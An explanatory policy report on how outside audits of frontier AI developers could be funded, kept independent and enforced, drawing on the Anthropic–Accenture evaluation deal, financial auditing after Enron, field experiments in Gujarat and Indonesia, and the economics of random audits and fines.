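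A safe harbour protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody has to compensate the victims. Capping damages at, say, twenty times the audit fee might be a reasonable compromise. In the example, the auditor would risk $20 million instead of $100 million. An insurer might cover that amount, and the auditor would still have a strong reason to do the work properly. The cap should not apply to an auditor who hides a problem.

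Auditors also need protection from their own clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by evaluation organisations and others, calls for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The legal costs of such a lawsuit could bankrupt a small non-profit even if it won.

### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

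On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

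Together that is $400 million a year, about twenty times the rough estimate above for the whole frontier market. At $300,000 a person, it would pay for more than 1,300 people. These are expected investments, and some of the money may go on software, training or computing, so the total doesn't show how many evaluators will work at Anthropic. Anthropic's share, $200 million a year, is only about 2% of what it spent in 2025, so a developer that wants outside evaluators can evidently afford to build an industry of them.

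A developer can also choose its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work, though the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would distribute the money, so an evaluator could criticise one company without losing that company's fee.

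Accenture has a second reason to keep Anthropic happy. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude-based services. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as the deal, and Accenture doesn't seem to meet one of the letter's minimum conditions, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

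There are reasonable arguments for the deal. Accenture is large enough to hire quickly and to survive a lawsuit. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could lose the contract without much harm even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year. As a heavy user, it also has an interest in finding faults that would affect its clients, though that interest is weaker for rare catastrophic faults than for everyday ones that clients would notice. Accenture might also prefer to report a serious fault privately and keep selling the product.

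The deal suggests a trade-off between an auditor's size and its independence. Firms big enough to bear an auditor's liability often have other business with AI developers, while organisations without such business tend to be small. Anthropic has hosted both kinds of auditor, since METR also works there.

### Are the non-profits independent enough?

Gyges, writing two days before the Accenture announcement, objected to METR's size as well as its revocable authority, arguing that about 35 people can't keep track of a company with thousands of employees. He also pointed to its social ties. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to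 have a conflict of interest.

METR's finances are also not fully separate from the industry, even though it refuses cash from developers. It accepts free tokens from them, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Its $10 million grant came from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along, but admits he can't prove it.

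In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust a body called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies if a charity tied to those companies funded it.

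The forum has a standard for independence, AEF-1, from December 2025. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that it has serious gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator, even one with no financial conflicts of interest, from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

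Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Free tokens are worth a lot, but they are fairly harmless when used to test the developer's own model. An evaluator who paid full price would be giving money to the company under test, and financial auditors don't pay to see a company's books. Free tokens for an evaluator's other research are closer to a gift. The social ties exist partly because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked at a developer or know people who have. Excluding them all would leave very few evaluators. It seems more practical to require disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before people move between industry and audit work in either direction, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

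METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, including its view that the company's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. That is some evidence of independence, but as Bak-Coleman argues, independence depends partly on whether outsiders believe it. METR applies a similar test in its own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after seeing the full details of a conflict.

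Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers give their findings little weight.

### When governments do the auditing

Other dangerous industries divide audit work between public bodies and private firms in different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studies nine of these arrangements, mostly in the United States. It splits each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

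Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, because there were fewer audits to do. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments, or experts they appoint, handle tests that require looking inside the most capable models. Private auditors under public supervision would handle most reviews of company procedures and security, along with standard question-and-answer tests.

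They also estimated how many people a public body would need by scaling the staff in other industries to the size of the US generative AI industry, about $25 billion a year in 2024.

| US audit regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
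| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States might need hundreds of people if the risks remain high and uncertain. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. The nuclear figure grows from 40 to as many as 2,000 only because they divide by the size of a very small industry. A rise in AI revenue would also increase the recommended staff even if the number of models stayed the same. Still, 300 people at $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year, less than the $100 million that Representative Obernolte proposed for the American centre.

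Stein and colleagues compared how governments have arranged audits, but they did not measure how well each arrangement works. Heavy public involvement doesn't guarantee effective audits. The US aviation regulator, for example, delegated much of the safety work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

The most useful idea may be to have a public body appoint the auditor. An auditor that wants repeat work has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses it, and a reason to be careful if a regulator does. The appointed auditor can still be a private firm that pays market salaries, and the developer can still fund the audit through a fee or levy. Stein and colleagues recommend funding safety institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees.

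### Does the market need a legal mandate?

Assurance for everyday AI use has many customers, who want it for their own protection, so an auditor who loses one can find another.

METR, Apollo and Accenture already audit frontier AI without a legal mandate. But donors and the developers themselves pay for this work, and a developer can end the arrangement when it likes. If the law required audits, a developer that dismissed its auditor would have to hire another. Total demand for audits would then no longer depend on whether developers liked the results, and an auditor could plan more than six weeks ahead.

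The law would have to do more than require an audit. The EU's code of practice helps somewhat by calling for free model access for external evaluators of the riskiest models, but evaluators would still need money for salaries. If a legislature required audits without setting a minimum scope, developers could buy the cheapest report available. Letting developers choose freely among auditors would give lenient ones an advantage. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

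A mandate would also increase demand for audits faster than the supply of auditors could grow. If six companies needed a thorough audit by the same date, they would compete for the same small group of people, and fees would rise or standards would fall. A legislature could avoid some of this by starting with one audit a year for the largest developers and widening the scope as more auditors qualified.

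## What does financial auditing show about auditors paid by their clients?

Company accounts have the longest history of compulsory audits. An American listed company must publish audited accounts every year, so if it dismisses its auditor, it has to hire another. But the company pays the auditor, as an AI developer would if audits became compulsory without a change in who pays for them.

### How an audit of accounts works

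A company's managers prepare its accounts according to published standards, which specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor only has to decide whether the accounts follow those standards, not what good accounts look like.

An auditor can't check every transaction in a large company, so they begin by setting a materiality level, the size of error that could change an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $50 million for a company that earns $1 billion before tax. The auditor then works out where errors of that size are most likely, tests the company's controls there and examines a sample of transactions.

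Double-entry bookkeeping makes fake transactions easier to detect because it records every transaction in two places. A company that invents a $1 million sale must also invent $1 million in cash or in money owed by a customer. The auditor can then ask the bank or the customer whether that money exists.

Finally, the audit firm signs an opinion. In a clean opinion, the firm states with reasonable assurance, but not certainty, that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". An adverse opinion means the firm considers the accounts misleading. Companies usually correct their accounts to avoid an adverse opinion, so an auditor has power over a client it is willing to lose.

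The median S&P 500 company paid $7.96 million for its 2024 audit and the mean was $12.2 million, according to FEI Daily's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, which covers about 470 companies. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue paid 0.057% of revenue, and those with $1 billion to $5 billion paid 0.116%. In Europe, listed companies paid an average of 0.13% between 2013 and 2020, according to IFAC's *Audit Fees Survey 2022*. Even at the lowest of these rates, an audit fee based on the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025 would be $5.5 million, about 15 times the example bill of $364,000 for checking one new AI model.

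### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed two laws, in 1933 and 1934, that made audits compulsory for companies that sell securities to the public. It considered using government auditors. A senator asked Arthur Carter, the head of the New York accountants' society, who would audit the auditors, and Carter answered "our conscience". Congress left the work to private firms, which largely policed themselves for the next seventy years.

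That arrangement ended after Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

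Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the client, but the Houston partners who ran the account could not. This weakens the argument that Accenture's size would keep it independent of Anthropic, because its evaluators' pay and promotion may still depend on one client.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step down after five years. Under Section 404, managers must assess the company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

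Section 404 cost much more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected. The SEC had estimated that the managers' part of the work would cost about $91,000 a year per company. In a 2005 survey by a finance executives' association, 217 mostly large companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.4 million, including auditors' fees. The association's figure fell to $1.7 million by 2007, partly because companies had learned what to do and partly because regulators had simplified the auditing standard. The surveys covered different companies, and executives had a reason to stress the cost, but legislators still have reason to be wary of early estimates for AI audits. Congress's audit office found in 2025 that when companies were newly required to get the auditor's opinion on their controls, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%.

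Other figures are poor measures of what the law cost. Ohio Society of CPAs' *Analysis shows fees triple in 20 years thanks to complexity* (2023) reports that the average audit fee rose from $681,000 in 2003 to $2.24 million in 2022. But overall prices rose by about 59% over that period, and new accounting standards made audits more complicated. The accounting researcher Ivy Zhang estimated a cost of $1.4 trillion, based on falls in share prices as Congress debated the law. But investors were also learning about new accounting scandals at the time, so it is hard to attribute the whole loss to the law.

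The benefits are just as hard to measure. The number of companies correcting past accounts rose to a peak in 2006, probably because closer checks exposed old errors, and has since fallen by more than half. Better audits may explain some of the fall, but there are also fewer listed companies.

### Who audits the auditors?

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a levy on brokers and on listed companies worth more than $75 million, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. The levy pays for the inspectors, but each company still pays its own auditor.

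The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and firms with fewer at least every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows the share of inspected audits at the six largest firms that failed this test, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

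| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all inspected firms, the rate was 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. A failed inspection does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and inspectors pick risky audits, which are probably worse than average. But more than twenty years after Enron, inspectors still often found that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence.

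The sudden improvement in 2025 might not be real. Across the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate fell from 20% to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced 14% to 17%, and that a fall this large had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The four reports have dates spread over nine weeks instead of the usual single date, and the article suggests on this basis that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. It describes this as speculation, since the process is secret. A change in which audits the inspectors picked could also explain part of the fall.

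The suspicion arises because the PCAOB has lost much of its political protection. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the levy by 18.4%, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*). The PCAOB has also proposed dropping the requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era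 Quality Control Rules*).

A levy therefore stops any single company from starving an overseer of money, but it doesn't stop the government from doing so.

### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their own auditors, so its history can't show what happens when somebody else pays. Evidence on that comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their environmental audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

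Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

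The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
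- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for smoke and dust particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of particle readings just below the limit, where a factory would look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

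The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in those under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

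Honest audits led the worst polluters to improve because they had penalties to fear, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but did so more than 70% of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

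### Where the comparison with AI fails

The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Accountants also work to agreed standards. An AI auditor often has neither a limit nor an agreed method, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would therefore be risky, because they might copy whatever method they expected the checker to use.

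Sampling also works less well for AI than for accounts. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 invoices, or no failures in 300 trials of a model, can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for accounts, where many small errors still add up to a small amount. But a model that helped with one in every hundred dangerous requests would be a serious problem, and there is no agreed materiality level for how rare such failures must be.

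AI testing has no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping. If a company leaves a payment out of its accounts, the bank still has a record of it, but there may be no independent record of an embarrassing test result that an AI developer leaves out. Regulators could create some of the missing cross-checks, for example by requiring every released model version to match a dated test record and then comparing the list of tests with the developer's computing logs. This would make it harder to hide a test, but it wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

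Financial accounts describe a year that has already ended, so the facts under audit don't change after the auditor signs. An AI audit is partly a prediction about a model that may soon change, and it also covers harms that never appear in the accounts of the company that caused them. Shareholders who lose money through false accounts can sue, and under its new strategy the PCAOB concentrates enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An overseer of AI auditors couldn't sensibly wait for damage before acting, because AI audits are meant to prevent it.

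The small number of AI developers would also make it hard to measure how accurate each auditor is. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of factories, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and compare thousands of readings. With six developers and 24 new models a year, an accuracy score for any one auditor would rest on very few audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a company works, which would suit AI because frontier developers take time to understand.

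### What carries over

AI auditors paid by the companies they audit would have almost the same incentive to please their clients as financial auditors do. Certification and limits on how long an auditor can serve did not overcome this incentive in Gujarat, so accrediting AI auditors probably wouldn't be enough either.

Governments have several ways to weaken the incentive while letting companies choose their auditors. The ban on consulting is the easiest to copy. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design, and a rule could forbid this. The European Union also makes listed companies change audit firms, normally after ten years. Congress rejected such a requirement in 2002, although three former SEC chairmen had supported it. There are so few AI evaluators that a developer required to change often would soon return to its first one.

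The Gujarat results support the stronger remedy of having a public body appoint and pay the auditor, provided that the fee covers the work. In England, a central body appoints auditors for most local councils and sets their fees, but only about 1% of councils had their 2022–23 audits finished on time, partly because fees were low and there were too few auditors.

Gujarat's prices also suggest an easy check for regulators, which is whether an audit's price could cover the cost of its tests. Model fees alone came to $156,000 in the example bill, so a regulator would have good reason to question an auditor who claimed to have done the same tests for $50,000.

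Surprise checks may be the most useful part to copy. Repeating five of the 24 yearly model checks, at $364,000 each, would cost about $1.8 million. The developer would have to save each model exactly as the auditor tested it, and the team repeating the checks would need some tests of its own to avoid repeating the first team's mistakes.

### A PCAOB for AI

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, which would give them legitimacy. As a non-profit outside government, it might keep up with the industry better than an agency could. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

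Twenty staff for the AI overseer would cost $6 million a year at $300,000 each, and the surprise checks would bring the total to about $7.8 million. That is nearly 40% of the frontier testing market estimated earlier, while the PCAOB's planned 2027 budget is about 2% of what American companies paid for audits in 2022. But six developers splitting the cost would each pay $1.3 million a year. Finding the twenty people would be harder than funding them, because they would have to come from the same small group as the auditors.

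A more basic objection is that an AI overseer set up today would have to write its own standards while the science is still unsettled, whereas the PCAOB could enforce standards that accountants had spent decades developing. Its inspectors might then reward good paperwork, because that is easier to check than whether an auditor understood the model. The overseer could reduce this risk by starting with rules on conflicts of interest, access and record-keeping, and adding technical standards as tests improve.

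The overseer might also be reluctant to punish auditors when there are few of them. Four firms collect 69% of American audit fees, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). In 2005, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of charging the firm, partly because they feared losing another large auditor so soon after Andersen collapsed. Even fewer organisations can test a frontier model, so banning one could leave a developer with no auditor. Fines, or bans on individual evaluators, would be more believable threats.

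Overseers can be corrupted too. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees gave KPMG the confidential list of audits that inspectors planned to examine, and one of them was looking for a job there. This could also happen with surprise checks of AI audits, especially as evaluators and developers recruit from each other. It would help to make inspectors wait before joining a company whose audits they have checked, and to choose at the last moment which audits to check.

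Political control is harder to fix. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove PCAOB board members at will, which left them exposed to removal when the SEC's leadership changed. A similar U.S. body for AI would probably have the same weakness. Congress could write a formula for the levy into law, so that cutting the levy would require a vote. It could also require the body to publish its inspectors' original findings alongside any changes its board makes, so that outsiders could see whether a sudden improvement came from better audits or from the board's changes.

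## Can random audits and large fines stretch a small budget?

Tax authorities check only a small share of returns each year and rely on penalties to discourage cheating on the rest. An AI regulator could similarly test a few models, chosen unpredictably, and impose a heavy fine whenever it proves a breach. Becker (1974) set out the economics of this approach in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. He assumed that people break a rule if they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying it.

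### When a breach doesn't pay

Suppose a developer would gain an amount g from a breach, perhaps by skipping safeguards or releasing a model early. The regulator audits the developer with probability p. If there is a breach, the audit finds and proves it with probability q, the detection probability, and the developer pays a fine F. On average the developer loses p × q × F, so a breach doesn't pay if

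p × q × F > g

The audit chance therefore has to exceed g/(q × F). If an audit costs c, the regulator spends p × c per firm on average, and the least it can spend while still deterring the breach is just over

c × g / (q × F)

Doubling the fine or the detection probability halves this amount, as does halving the gain or the cost of an audit. The audit cost c does not appear in the first condition because what the regulator pays for its tests doesn't matter to a developer. Cheaper tests improve deterrence only if the regulator uses them to audit more often. The probability of an audit can't exceed 100%, so if q × F is smaller than g, a breach is profitable even for a developer that is certain to be audited.

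Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would gain $500 million from a breach. An EU-style fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. The table shows how often the regulator would have to audit, and what that would cost per firm if each audit cost $364,000, as in the example bill.

| Fine | Audit chance needed if q = 0.5 | Audit chance needed if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 33% ($121,000) | 19% ($67,000) |
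| $1.5 billion | 67% ($243,000) | 37% ($135,000) |
| $600 million | Impossible | 93% ($337,000) |
| $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |

A fine capped at $1 million, as in California, is too small to deter violations even if an audit were certain, however cheap the test. California's cap applies to each violation, but the state would have to prove more than 500 separate violations to cancel out the gain from breaking the rules.

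Auditing at random saves little when the audit is this cheap. With a $1.5 billion fine and q at 0.9, the regulator saves about $229,000 per firm compared with auditing everyone, or $1.4 million for six firms. The saving is larger for expensive checks. Testing 24 models a year for one kind of rare failure, at more than $3.3 million each, would cost about $80 million. If the temptation to break the rules were the same for every model, giving each a 37% chance of being tested would reduce that to about $30 million.

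The assumed gain of $500 million may be too low, since it is less than four days of this developer's turnover. A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' worth. It could not deter a breach that brought in more extra profit than that, even if the regulator caught every breach.

A regulator could also make the developer give up its gain. The condition then becomes p × q × (F + g) > g, and with a $1.5 billion fine and q at 0.5, the required chance of an audit falls from 67% to 50%. This hardly helps if the fine is capped at $1 million, because p × q would still have to exceed 99.8%. The regulator would also have to prove how much the developer had gained, which is difficult when the gain is a few weeks' lead over a competitor.

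### Why not a tiny audit chance and an enormous fine?

If a developer cares only about the average fine, a regulator can halve the audit chance, double the fine and deter breaches just as well at half the cost. By the same reasoning, Becker concludes that the cheapest policy is an audit chance close to zero and a fine high enough to make up for it. Unlike prison, a fine costs society little, because it mostly moves money from one owner to another. In the example, if the fine were a full year's turnover, the regulator would need to audit only a little over 2% of the time, even with q at 0.5.

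The first of several reasons not to go that far is that the developer may be unable to pay. A start-up with $300 million in assets can't lose more than $300 million, however large the fine. If it would gain $200 million from a breach and q is 0.5, its average loss is only $150 million even if an audit is certain. A fine based on turnover is also smallest for start-ups with valuable models but little revenue.

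Courts may be unwilling to impose the fine. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very high, which makes convictions more expensive to obtain. Suppose doubling the fine from $1.5 billion to $3 billion makes judges demand so much more evidence that q falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Then q × F falls from $750 million to $600 million, and the larger fine deters less than the smaller one.

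Very large fines can also be out of proportion to the offence. The EU's AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, so a court would probably not allow the maximum for a late document. Proportionate fines also help deter worse offences. If a late document and a faked safety test carry the same fine, a developer that has already missed the deadline has less reason not to fake the test. And if fines are rare but enormous, one company might lose a year's revenue while others that are equally guilty pay nothing.

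The auditor may be wrong. If audits wrongly find a breach at a fraction r of compliant firms, obeying the rule has an average cost of p × r × F, and the condition for deterrence becomes

p × (q − r) × F > g

If an audit catches a real violation half the time (q = 0.5) and wrongly finds one 5% of the time (r = 0.05), the audit chance has to rise from 67% to 74% with a fine of $1.5 billion. A company that obeyed the rule would then lose an average of $56 million per audit round to mistaken findings. Regulators can reduce r by requiring a second test before they impose a fine, but this adds to the cost and may also lower q.

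Some harms are too large for any fine to cover. When conviction is certain, Becker would set the fine equal to the harm from one more offence plus the added cost of catching and convicting the offender. A breach that led to $100 billion in damage would therefore require a fine of twice the turnover of the developer in the example, and no fine can undo deaths. Stopping the release is a better response to such risks. The European Commission has the power to do this, but California does not.

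Whether to raise the fine or the chance of an audit also depends on attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk are deterred more by a larger fine than by an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of people who like risk. Becker used this to explain the common view among judges that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. A company's shareholders may dislike the risk of a huge fine, but the executive who decides on a release may earn a bonus from it and leave before any case reaches court. Frequent audits would probably worry that executive more than a distant threat to the company's finances.

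### Why the auditor should be unpredictable

Economists call the contest between an auditor and a firm an inspection game. If the developer knows that the regulator will audit, and the fine is large enough, it complies. The audit then finds nothing, so the regulator is tempted to save money by not auditing. But if the regulator stops, the developer can break the rule without being caught, which gives the regulator a reason to start again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

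For the developer to be indifferent, the audit chance has to be g/(q × F), which is 67% in the example with a $1.5 billion fine and q at 0.5. Now let x be the chance that the developer breaks the rule and b the value to the regulator of proving a breach. The regulator is indifferent when x × q × b = c, so

x = c / (q × b)

If b is $100 million and an audit costs $364,000, the developer breaks the rule 0.7% of the time.

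Oddly, these formulas imply that in the stable outcome, a larger fine reduces the number of audits but leaves the number of breaches unchanged. Cheaper audits reduce breaches but leave the number of audits unchanged. This is because the regulator is willing to audit even when a breach is unlikely, so the developer has to break the rule less often to avoid provoking audits. Halving the cost of an audit halves the breach rate. Cheaper testing can therefore help even though c does not appear in the condition for deterrence, provided the fine is large enough to make deterrence possible.

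The regulator can do better still by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit 70% of models and the developer believes it, complying is always the developer's better choice. The promise is hard to keep after several years of clean audits, when a finance ministry may see the programme as a waste. A law that fixed the audit rate and protected its funding would make the promise more believable.

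The choice of which models to audit still has to be unpredictable. If a regulator checked every third model, a developer could break the rules on the other two. A public lottery would prevent this if it were held after developers had submitted tamper-evident hashes of their test records. There would also be no list of audits to leak beforehand.

### What happened when researchers changed the audit chance

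*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of a higher chance of audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Projects normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the national audit agency. Before construction began, Olken's survey staff told a randomly chosen group of the villages that an audit was certain, and the agency confirmed this by letter about two months later. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

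To measure the theft, Olken sent his own engineers to dig ten holes at random points along each finished road and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the village had used. They also surveyed local prices and wages. Olken had four short test roads built to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

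The share of spending that went missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit chance and 19.2% in villages that expected a certain audit. Villages audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop. An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken suggests that an audit chance of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit for less, though he did not test this.

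Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain (p = 100%). The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or faulty tendering, and they hardly ever found evidence strong enough for a prosecution, so q × F was small. It was probably larger for village heads who faced re-election within two years, since voters could punish them without the proof a court requires. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money went missing in their villages when an audit was certain. An AI regulator could easily end up in the auditors' position, with a long list of missing documents and no proof that anyone released a dangerous model.

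The audits also shifted some of the misconduct. Project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken acknowledges that this could have innocent explanations, such as relatives working harder. But a developer that knows which three benchmarks a regulator uses has a similar incentive to concentrate its effort on those benchmarks.

A Danish experiment shows how much the effect of tax audits depends on whether the authority has another source of information. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit.

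The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that others reported. Most of what an AI developer tells a regulator about its tests is also reported by nobody else, so random audits should have scope to make that reporting more accurate. Independent records, such as a cloud provider's log of computing use, could make some audits unnecessary.

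### When random inspections did little

The least encouraging evidence for random audits comes from an experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, separate from the one on auditors' pay. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty.

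Compliance rose only slightly among the plants given extra random inspections. The 2014 working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited as plants in the comparison group, but that the regulator found no additional extreme polluters. The regulator reserved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters, so an average inspection cost a plant in the group with extra inspections about half as much as it cost one in the comparison group.

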